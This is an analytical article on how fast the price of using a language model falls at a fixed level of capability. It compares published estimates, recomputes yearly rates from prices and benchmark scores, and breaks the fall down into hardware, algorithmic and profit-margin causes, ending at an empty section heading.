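# How fast the price of using a language model falls at a fixed level of capability

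## What is being priced, and the claim of a tenfold fall each year

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. A company trains the model on a very large body of writing, then runs it for customers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. People who use a chatbot usually pay a flat monthly subscription, or nothing. Businesses and software developers mostly pay according to how much text they send to the model and how much it generates. Sellers publish these prices, and most research on the cost of using AI relies on them.

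The price of using a language model has fallen quickly since November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the general public, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found yearly falls from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. The head of OpenAI has put the fall at tenfold a year. One economist, who tracked cheap, mid-priced and expensive models as separate product classes, found that prices took more than a year to halve. These results conflict less than they appear to, because they track the prices of different things.

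### Tokens and prices

Sellers price language models per million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often only part of a word, and an English word averages one or two tokens. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens (the text a customer sends), output tokens (the text the model generates) and cached input tokens (input the system processed and stored during an earlier request). For GPT-6 Sol, a million tokens cost $2 as input, $0.20 as cached input and $10 as output. Output costs more because a model generates it one token at a time, whereas it can process a whole prompt in a single pass. The bill is the total of the charges for each kind of token. In an example from Gizmodo, a customer uses 10 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $10 per million for input and $50 per million for output, and owes $350.

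To give a model one price, an analyst has to blend its input and output prices, and there is no standard ratio for doing so. GPT-4 cost $30 for input and $60 for output when OpenAI released it in March 2023. A plain average gives $45. Andrew Ng, in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, assumed 80% input and got $36. Epoch's price table lists $37.50, which matches a 3:1 ratio of input to output. Actual use can involve a much higher share of input than any of these. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated medical research, Claude Opus 5 used about 19 input tokens for every output token. The choice of ratio has little effect on a trend if the analyst uses the same one throughout and both prices move together, but it matters a good deal when the old and new prices come from different sources.

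### What counts as equally capable

To measure how the price of a fixed level of performance changes, researchers need to know whether two models perform equally well. They generally use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The two most important here are MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. In Epoch's table, GPT-3 scores 43.9%, GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first version of ChatGPT) 64.8%, and GPT-4 86%. GPQA Diamond is a much harder set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search doesn't easily turn up the answers. GPT-4 scored 33% on it, only eight percentage points above guessing, so "GPT-4's level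 on GPQA" is a lower standard than it sounds.

The usual procedure is to pick a benchmark threshold, such as GPT-3.5's 64.8% on MMLU, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Sources can report different scores for the same model. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, gets 87% in Epoch's table and 88.7% in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), a paper that tracks OpenAI's price cuts. A difference of that size can decide whether a model passes. The best-known price histories also use thresholds that were impressive between 2021 and 2024 but are ordinary today. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that models now exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks in general.

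### Five prices that are easily confused

The simplest measure is the list price of one particular model, which often does not change at all. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked several hundred models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many companies. Closed models, which only their developer or its partners can offer, mostly kept their launch price. Their prices had a 1.8% chance of changing in any given week, compared with 5.5% for models that anyone may download and host. One exception is GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by 80% in 2026 (Roytburg, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, 2026). In general, however, a customer who stays with one closed model benefits little from the widely reported fall in prices.

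The average price customers pay also depends on which models they choose and what discounts they get. Demirer and colleagues found it roughly flat through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports a later fall of 41% among US businesses that use Ramp's payment software, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Part of this fall came from price cuts and part from customers moving to cheaper models. Caching also lowers the average below list prices. According to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, businesses paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, against a list price of $3.

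The constant-capability price is the lowest price, at a given date, of any model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Most of the dramatic claims about falling prices refer to this measure. In the same data that show a flat average price for 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model in GPT-4's class had fallen by a factor of 1,000 over two years. Both findings are correct. Customers used the savings to buy better models, and many ignored the cheapest offer. Downloadable models cost roughly 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, but accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025.

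None of these figures measures the cost of a finished piece of work. Cost per task is the number of tokens a task takes multiplied by their prices, and models differ widely in how many tokens they use. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 for input and $25 for output in the price list of *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), and OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, so Opus 5 is 25% more expensive per token. In *DrugTargetWorld*, though, one run of the test cost about twice as much with Opus 5 ($4.14) as with GPT-5.6 Sol ($2.02), because Opus 5 also used about one and a half times as many input tokens and nearly three times as many output tokens.

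Finally, one can track the price of the best model available at any given time. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* cost $8 for input and $40 for output, and Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running record of model prices, noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same. Measured on output, the price of the best model fell by a third in five years. The fall was not steady, since OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 for input and $150 for output.

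### Following a product tier instead of a capability

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, shows how much the result depends on which of these quantities is measured. Du compiled 62 input-token prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers by market position and price: economy (under $0.50 per million tokens), mid-range ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (above $5). Du then fitted an exponential decline to each tier. On the fitted curves, economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-range prices every 1.55 years, which works out to dividing the price by about 1.9 and 1.6 each year. The flagship curve had a half-life of 3.59 years but explained only 3% of the variation, and Du concludes that no exponential trend applies to that tier.

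These rates are far below tenfold, and the way Du drew the tiers explains much of the gap. Each tier covers a roughly constant price level, while the capability of its models changes. When performance that used to cost $30 becomes available for less than fifty cents, the models that offer it belong to a cheaper tier, and neither tier's curve records the whole drop. The curves also fit loosely in the two cheaper tiers, where they explain 19% and 31% of the variation. In a separate calculation based on a composite quality score, Du estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell 143-fold (99.3%) between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or about sixfold per year. Du's half-lives measure how the price of a typical cheap or mid-range product changes, so they are not evidence against a rapid fall at constant capability.

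### Turning two prices into a yearly rate

Published claims cover different lengths of time, and a 280-fold fall in one period cannot be set beside a 1,000-fold fall in another until both are yearly rates. If a price is divided by *N* every year, then after *m* months the total fall is *N* to the power of *m*/12. Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = (old price / new price)^(12 / *m*)

A price that drops from $8 to $2 in 24 months has fallen fourfold, which is a rate of 4^(12/24), or 2× per year. The annual rate is sensitive to the length of the interval, especially when the interval is short, because the length is in the exponent.

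### "LLMflation"

The tenfold figure became widely known through Appenzeller (2024), *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller collected MMLU scores from developers and outside evaluators, recovered old prices from the Internet Archive, and took the simple average of input and output prices where they differed. To keep the search manageable, Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Llama models hosted by other companies. The series records the cheapest model each month with an MMLU score of at least 42.

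The price series begins in November 2021 with GPT-3, then the only model at that level, at $60 per million tokens. It ends in November 2024 with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, at $0.06. The price fell 1,000-fold in 36 months, which is exactly 10× per year by the formula. At a higher threshold of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12× per year.

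Appenzeller acknowledged weaknesses in the method. Developers can train a model on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, which would raise its score without making it more useful. Some of the scores came from tests that gave the model several solved examples first. Other models may have been slightly cheaper in some months. Appenzeller also considered the future rate "very hard to predict" because the decline had several independent causes, some of which might weaken.

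Epoch's table nevertheless supports the result for GPT-3's level. It covers more developers and blends prices differently, and it shows the price falling from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or between 10× and 11× per year. Buyers at the end of the period also got more than the threshold required, since Llama 3.2 3B scores 64% on MMLU in Epoch's data. The post does not establish that the same rate applies at other levels of performance or on other tests.

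### Stanford's 280-fold fall

The most quoted figure is probably the one in the *AI Index 2025*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The price of a model that matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B became available. HAI describes this as a more than 280-fold reduction in "approximately 18 months".

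The two prices match Epoch's table, but the 18-month interval is wrong. Epoch dates GPT-3.5 to 30 November 2022 and the Gemini model to 3 October 2024, 22 months apart. A fall from $20 to $0.07 over 22 months is 22× per year, rather than the 43× per year that 18 months would imply.

The choice of starting point matters even more. On 6 March 2023, a little over three months after GPT-3.5, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2. It scored 68% on MMLU, which meets the same threshold. From that release, the price fell from $2 to $0.07 in 19 months, or about 8× per year. A single product launch accounts for the difference between 22× and 8×. The $20 price was real, and leaving it out would be as arbitrary as starting from it, but prices after March 2023 fell much more slowly than 22× per year.

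### Altman's tenfold rule

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *Three Observations*, a short essay on the economics of AI. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". As evidence, he said that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

A 150-fold fall in 16 months would be about 43× per year, more than four times the tenfold annual rate it is supposed to illustrate. The 150-fold figure also does not fit the two models that Altman named. The table below applies the formula to OpenAI's models, using Epoch's prices and dates, with intervals rounded to whole months. The MMLU score for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, comes from *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*; the other scores are Epoch's.

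| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 | Yearly rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | – | – | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 2.5-fold | 4× | 87% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5-fold | 4× | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 144-fold | 42× | 82% |
| GPT-4o, new version | August 2024 | $4.38 | 8.6-fold | 4.6× | at least 87% |

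Between the models Altman named, the price fell fivefold. Ng made a similar comparison in 2024, after OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-4o, and found a drop from $36 to $4 in 17 months, which is 79% per year, or a factor of 4.7. The drop is close to 150-fold only for GPT-4o mini, which is most likely the model Altman had in mind.

Whether GPT-4o mini offers the same "given level of AI" as GPT-4 depends on the test. It scores four points lower on MMLU and is missing from Epoch's list of models that reach GPT-4's score. But it reaches GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, and it ranks well above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A business that used GPT-4 to draft emails could probably have switched and saved more than 99%, though one that relied on GPT-4's breadth of knowledge might have noticed worse answers.

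Altman's rule is better supported than his example. On 5 February 2025, days before his essay, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scores 88% on MMLU and costs $0.18 in Epoch's table. The price therefore fell 208-fold from GPT-4's $37.50 in just under two years, or more than 16× per year.

### What two prices leave out

That last calculation is as fragile as the others. Before Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model in Epoch's table with GPT-4's MMLU score cost $2.19 and had been on sale since May 2024. The same calculation on 4 February 2025 would have given a rate of less than 5× per year. A day later, with Gemini 2.0 Flash included, it would have given more than three times that rate. The price of a fixed level of capability falls in steps, with long flat stretches in between, so a rate calculated from two points depends on which side of a step each one lies. Over short intervals, the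 annual rates become absurd. For example, the tenfold drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo in about three months amounts to more than 5,000× per year.

Two points also cannot show whether the decline is speeding up or slowing down, and they give no margin of error. They do not separate a fall in the cost of running a model from a fall in the seller's profit. This is a serious gap because most of these series begin with a model that had no competitor at its level, so its seller could charge more. A threshold on one benchmark also may not represent the work customers want done.

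Both claims come from people with a financial interest in them. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build products on language models, and cheaper inference makes those companies more valuable. Appenzeller ends his post by telling readers it is a great time to be an entrepreneur. OpenAI sells tokens and needs very large sums to build data centres. Altman's essay links falling prices to "much more use" and argues that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. These interests are a reason to check the arithmetic. Appenzeller published a method, and Epoch's separately compiled prices give nearly the same rate. Altman gave a ratio without the prices behind it, and the rate for the two models in his example works out to about 4× per year.

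## From price per token to cost per task: the systematic estimates

A rate calculated from two prices depends heavily on which two an analyst picks. Researchers can reduce this dependence by fitting a line through every model that lowered the price of a given level of performance. Epoch AI did this in March 2025 with prices per token and found a median fall of 50× per year. A group at MIT, and later Epoch, instead measured the cost of answering a benchmark's questions. Their estimates are lower, mostly between 5× and 13× per year.

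### Epoch's token prices

Epoch combined its own data with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. It gave each model a single price, an average of the input and output prices weighted 3:1. Where a developer sold access to its own model, Epoch used the developer's price. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, it used the median price across hosting companies. If a price changed after release, Epoch counted the new price as a separate observation.

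The scores came from six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Chatbot Arena, HumanEval (programming problems), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and MATH level 5 (harder ones). Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. Epoch then went through the later models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than any before it. If the series had at least four observations, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

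ln(price) = *a* − *b* × *t*

With *t* in years, the price is divided by *e*^*b* each year. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because their price per token is a poor measure of the cost of an answer.

Epoch's table shows the data behind its lowest and highest estimates, 9× and 900× per year. The lowest is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU. A line fitted to the six successively cheaper offers at that level gives a fall of 9.4× per year, close to the 8× calculated from the first and last prices alone. The series covers 19 months, and no single model dominates it.

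The high end matches GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, which rests on four models:

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | 53% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 | 56% |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, new version | $2.19 | 61% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 62-fold in seven months. Fitting Epoch's line to these four points gives a fall of roughly 880× per year. No buyer saw a fall that large, because the yearly rate extends the seven-month trend for another five months. At that pace, GPT-4o's level of performance would have cost less than one cent per million tokens by May 2025.

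Most of the fall comes from Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft. Up to September the price had dropped only 3.4-fold, a rate of about 29× per year. Phi 4's score exactly equals the threshold. When Epoch compared two sets of GPQA Diamond results for the same models, the scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the series would have continued through DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same fit would give about 150× per year.

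When Epoch repeated the analysis using only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose from 50× to 200×. Epoch took this as a sign that the decline had sped up, but was less sure that the fastest falls would last. Some of the rise may come from the method, since the remaining data cover only 13 months.

### Why the price per token stopped being enough

Leaving out reasoning models made sense in early 2025, but they have since become a large part of the market. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight of them on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more in total, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens. When a model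 is given the same question twice, one run can produce up to 9.7 times as much intermediate working as the other.

Epoch had anticipated the problem and checked it for six of its series, using the token counts from its own tests. The cost of running the test and the price per token had fallen at similar rates. The two rates differed most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where they were 200× and 400× per year. The series did not include any reasoning models, so the check does not show whether the same holds for them.

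### MIT's benchmark costs

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch's test records, by the lowest available price, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models. The tests were GPQA Diamond; a set of practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix bugs in real software.

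For each benchmark they estimated one equation:

ln(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error

The score term accounts for better models costing more, and β₂ measures how cost changes over time at a given score, so cost falls by a factor of *e*^(−β₂) each year. The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%.

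The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. This biases the result towards falling prices, because it removes newer models that cost more and score lower than older ones. The sample is still right for a customer who always takes the best offer. The table gives results with and without the excluded models.

| Benchmark | Observations in main sample | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
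|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME practice papers | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× | 1.6× |

All three intervals are wide enough to include both a rate of 6× and Altman's tenfold rule. For SWE-bench Verified, the lower bound is below 1×, which would mean a rising cost, so these data cannot rule out that software work of a fixed quality got no cheaper. This is a serious gap because programming is one of the main things businesses buy these models for.

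The rate of decline also differs widely between levels of performance on the same benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and fitted each group separately, the cost fell 31× per year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. They had no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where the cost dropped suddenly. Epoch's 2025 study had also found faster falls at higher levels.

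Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations for finding a slower price decline than Epoch did. Their method counts the extra tokens that newer models use, their fits include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The missing early years are the weakest explanation, since Epoch's own rates went up when it excluded data from before 2024. The number of models matters more, because with 53 observations a single model like Phi 4 cannot multiply the result several times over.

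Other work on cost per answer gives a similar spread. Erol and colleagues (2025) calculated the "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer, by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Gundlach and colleagues report that it fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH-500 but only 3.2 per year on the 2024 AIME problems. Both tests consist of mathematics problems, so the rate depends on more than the subject.

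Prices have fallen much more slowly across the whole market than among the best offers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusting for quality with a score estimated from many benchmarks. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year from 2025 to 2026, or a factor of about 2.1. Tracking each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a factor of only 1.1. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. This is consistent with the MIT result, because a customer who looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score can save a great deal even while the typical model on sale uses more tokens per task.

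### Epoch's estimate of 2026

In September 2026 Epoch published a new estimate, using a method closer to MIT's. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured how much the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen since 2023. The cost fell about 47% per quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴), a 13× fall.

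The rate again depends on the test. Costs fell 7× to 10× per year on game puzzles and 16× to 19× on mathematics, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report. MIT's data also show a faster fall in mathematics than in science. The decline is also uneven over time. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could...* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

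The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the capability ages. Just after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls 66% per quarter, or by a factor of 75 per year. Two years later, it falls 32% per quarter, or by a factor of 4.7 per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

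This pattern helps reconcile the earlier studies. Each of Epoch's 2025 series began on the day a model set a record, and the shortest ones covered only the months that followed, when prices drop fastest. The pattern may also explain why MIT found different rates at different scores. Models had only recently reached the highest scores in that sample, while cheap models had been reaching the lowest ones for some time. A buyer estimating what a present capability will cost in a year therefore needs to know how long it has been available.

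### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with OpenAI's o3, which they date to 31 January 2025. They estimate that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. They estimate that the cost fell 725-fold, which is about 81× per year. At the average rate of 13× per year, it would have fallen only 47-fold.

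The date is when OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model in the same series. It did not release the full o3 until April 2025. In January, 75% was close to the best score of any model on sale, so the example starts in the phase when costs fall fastest. If the rate of decline slowed from 75× to 4.7× per year over two years, the cost would fall very roughly 100-fold in the first 18 months.

Much of the rest may come from OpenAI cutting Luna's price by 80% after launch. If the $0.0004 reflects that cut, the same answers cost about $0.002 each when Luna came out, and the cost had fallen 145-fold by then, or 28× per year. This drop was for one score on one test in favourable conditions, and a business can't count on repeating it.

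### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples compare how long each technology takes to become cheaper by the same factor. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, TechSpot reports. At 13× per year, AI becomes 100 times cheaper in less than 22 months, about an eighteenth of the time. The yearly declines are 13× for AI and roughly 1.9× for DNA sequencing, 1.5× for computing, 1.15× for batteries and 1.05× for electricity.

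The AI measurements cover three years, and only coarser evidence extends the trend back to GPT-3 in 2021. The other series cover decades, including long stretches when the technology was mature. The computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. Even so, the slower rate for a two-year-old capability, 4.7×, is well above the average for any of the four other series. A more serious problem is that two models with the same benchmark score may differ in almost everything else, whereas a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1900 and 1973.

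### Contamination and narrow specialisation

All of these estimates except Zhu's whole-market figures depend on finding the cheapest model that passes a test, so a cheap model whose score overstates its ability can distort them. Contamination, or training on the test questions, can cause this. It makes the measured rate of decline too high if it helps newer, cheaper models more than the older, expensive ones they replace. If it raised every score equally, it would have little effect on the rate. Epoch acknowledges that developers' use of knowledge about benchmarks in training "seems to have become more common since 2024". Its fastest price falls also begin then, which makes the 200× median the least secure of its figures.

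Zhu tested how much this matters by removing the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the estimated price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original 0.73. A price index depends on the size of the quality gaps between models as well as their order, and removing the suspect benchmarks changed those gaps. Agreement between benchmarks on how models rank therefore doesn't show that a price trend is reliable.

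Even without contamination, a model can be better at some kinds of questions than others. Phi 4 equals GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but in Epoch's data it ranks below even the older GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers. The price of matching GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena fell about 170× per year, a fifth of the rate on GPQA Diamond. The cheapest substitute for GPT-4 also depended on what it was needed for. In October 2024, a model that matched GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena cost $0.07 per million tokens, while the cheapest one that matched it on MMLU cost $2.19, about 31 times as much. A customer who needed a model to match GPT-4 on both could not have paid the lower price.

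Epoch's researchers accept much of this. The 2025 study says that benchmarks leave out important abilities and features such as speed. Roodman and Bye consider their figures "reasonably representative of reality" but warn against reading them as exact. Using several benchmarks protects against a fault in any one of them, but not against a general tendency to train models for tests. The gap between tests at GPT-4's level narrowed in February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and Chatbot Arena as well as on MMLU.

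## Why prices fall: hardware, algorithms and profit margins

The price of a token depends on what an hour of computing costs, how many tokens the hardware produces in that hour, and how much the seller adds on top:

price per token = (hourly cost of a chip / tokens it produces per hour) × (1 + markup)

In an invented example, a company pays $2 an hour for a chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its customers. The chip produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost the company about $0.56. With a markup of 80%, the price is $1 per million. If the hourly cost then falls by 30%, the chip's output triples and competition pushes the markup down to 20%, the price drops to about $0.16. These changes divide the price by 1.43, 3 and 1.5 respectively, for a combined factor of 6.4. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their sizes using logarithms, which can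 be added.

### How a chip comes to produce more tokens

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A new generation of GPUs usually costs more per hour than the old one but also produces more tokens per hour, so the cost per token depends on the ratio of the two. The other technical improvements let a given chip produce more tokens.

The simplest way to reduce the computation per token is to use a smaller model. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a standard model uses all of them to compute each token. Developers can make up for a smaller size by training on more text, or by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training on more text makes training less efficient, but developers pay for training once and save on every token afterwards. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that a model with 1 billion parameters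 outperformed one from three years earlier with 175 billion.

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which Du counts as an 18-fold cut in computation. The cost saving is probably smaller, since all 671 billion still take up memory and the system has to route each token to the right experts. Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues compared on GPQA Diamond, many of the cheapest at medium and high scores were mixture-of-experts models, while standard models were cheapest at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer on average, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

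Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Appenzeller expected a move from 16 bits per number to 4, which would raise output at least fourfold because the chip moves less data and does simpler arithmetic. Companies can't repeat that step many times because few bits remain.

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Batching uses one fetch to serve many customers at once, which spreads the cost among them. Larger batches produce more tokens per hour, but each customer waits longer, so faster service costs more. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives the same multiples for its own model.

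Speculative decoding also saves time. A small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a slow step. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that a better draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Rewriting the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, helped cut the total cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI also credits better load balancing, which keeps chips from sitting idle, with a dramatic saving, but gives no figure.

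Finally, a system can avoid repeating work. As a model reads a prompt, it stores, or caches, intermediate results that it needs for its answer. If the next request begins with the same text, the system can reuse them. This matters most for agents, which carry out a task in many steps and resend the whole conversation at each one. OpenAI's agent software adds text only at the end of the conversation, because a change near the beginning would make the stored results after it useless. Cached tokens take little computation, so sellers can charge far less for them.

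### MIT's decomposition

Gundlach and colleagues, whose MIT study found that prices fell roughly 5× to 10× per year, also tried to divide the fall among these causes. They could not observe markups, so they used open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because hosting companies compete. The cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell 4.6× per year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on the AIME practice papers. They estimated the gain in algorithmic efficiency by dividing these rates by the yearly improvement in hardware, which they put at 1.43×. They estimated the effect of competition by dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight models.

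| Factor | GPQA Diamond | Share of the fall (logarithms) | AIME practice papers | Share of the fall (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Competition | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

Algorithms are the largest factor on both tests, at about 3× per year. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and serving software.

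Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware figure from a 2024 analysis by Rahman, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. The title suggests a yearly factor of 1.3, but they interpret the 30% as the annual drop in the cost of a fixed amount of performance, which gives a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7). Using 1.3 slightly strengthens Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion, because algorithms then account for 3.5× on GPQA Diamond and 3.6× on AIME, or 76% and 52% of the fall.

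The assumption about open-weight models is harder to test. A constant markup by hosting companies, say 30%, would not affect the trend, but a changing one would bias the estimate. If more hosts entered the market and margins shrank, some of the 3× is due to competition. Conversely, OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved their serving software faster than the hosting companies did, in which case some of the fall attributed to competition is technical. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval runs from 2.2× to 9.6× for open-weight models and from 2.4× to 11.5× for all models, so the data can't distinguish a competition factor of 1.15 from no effect.

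The choice of sample affects these estimates most. The figures above exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond shrank from 4.6× to 1.2×. Hardware alone would have lowered prices by more than that, so the algorithmic factor was 0.85×, meaning efficiency got worse. On AIME the algorithmic factor dropped to 1.9×. Repeating the whole calculation with unrestricted samples reverses the ranking and makes competition the largest factor on both tests, accounting for about 85% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 50% on AIME.

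The restricted sample shows what a careful buyer could get, but not that the typical open-weight model became three times as efficient each year. Many developers were working towards other goals, such as speed or abilities that these tests don't measure.

Outside evidence gives the 3× figure only limited support. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware, or about 1.8× per year. Tadepalli (2026) says in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of algorithmic efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

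Du reaches a more extreme result, in which hardware contributed −0.9% of the fall in costs and a residual contributed 103.7%. Du attributes the residual to software and model design but does not show how either number was calculated. A residual calculated from prices would also include any change in markups, and Du argues elsewhere in the paper that competition has driven the fall since May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14.

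Du's best evidence on markups is a comparison of two reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and early in 2025 DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55, or 96% less. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. R1's price shows that a reasoning model could be cheap to run, provided DeepSeek was not selling at a loss, but it doesn't establish what o1 cost OpenAI, which may have been running a larger or less efficient model.

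### The price cuts of 2026

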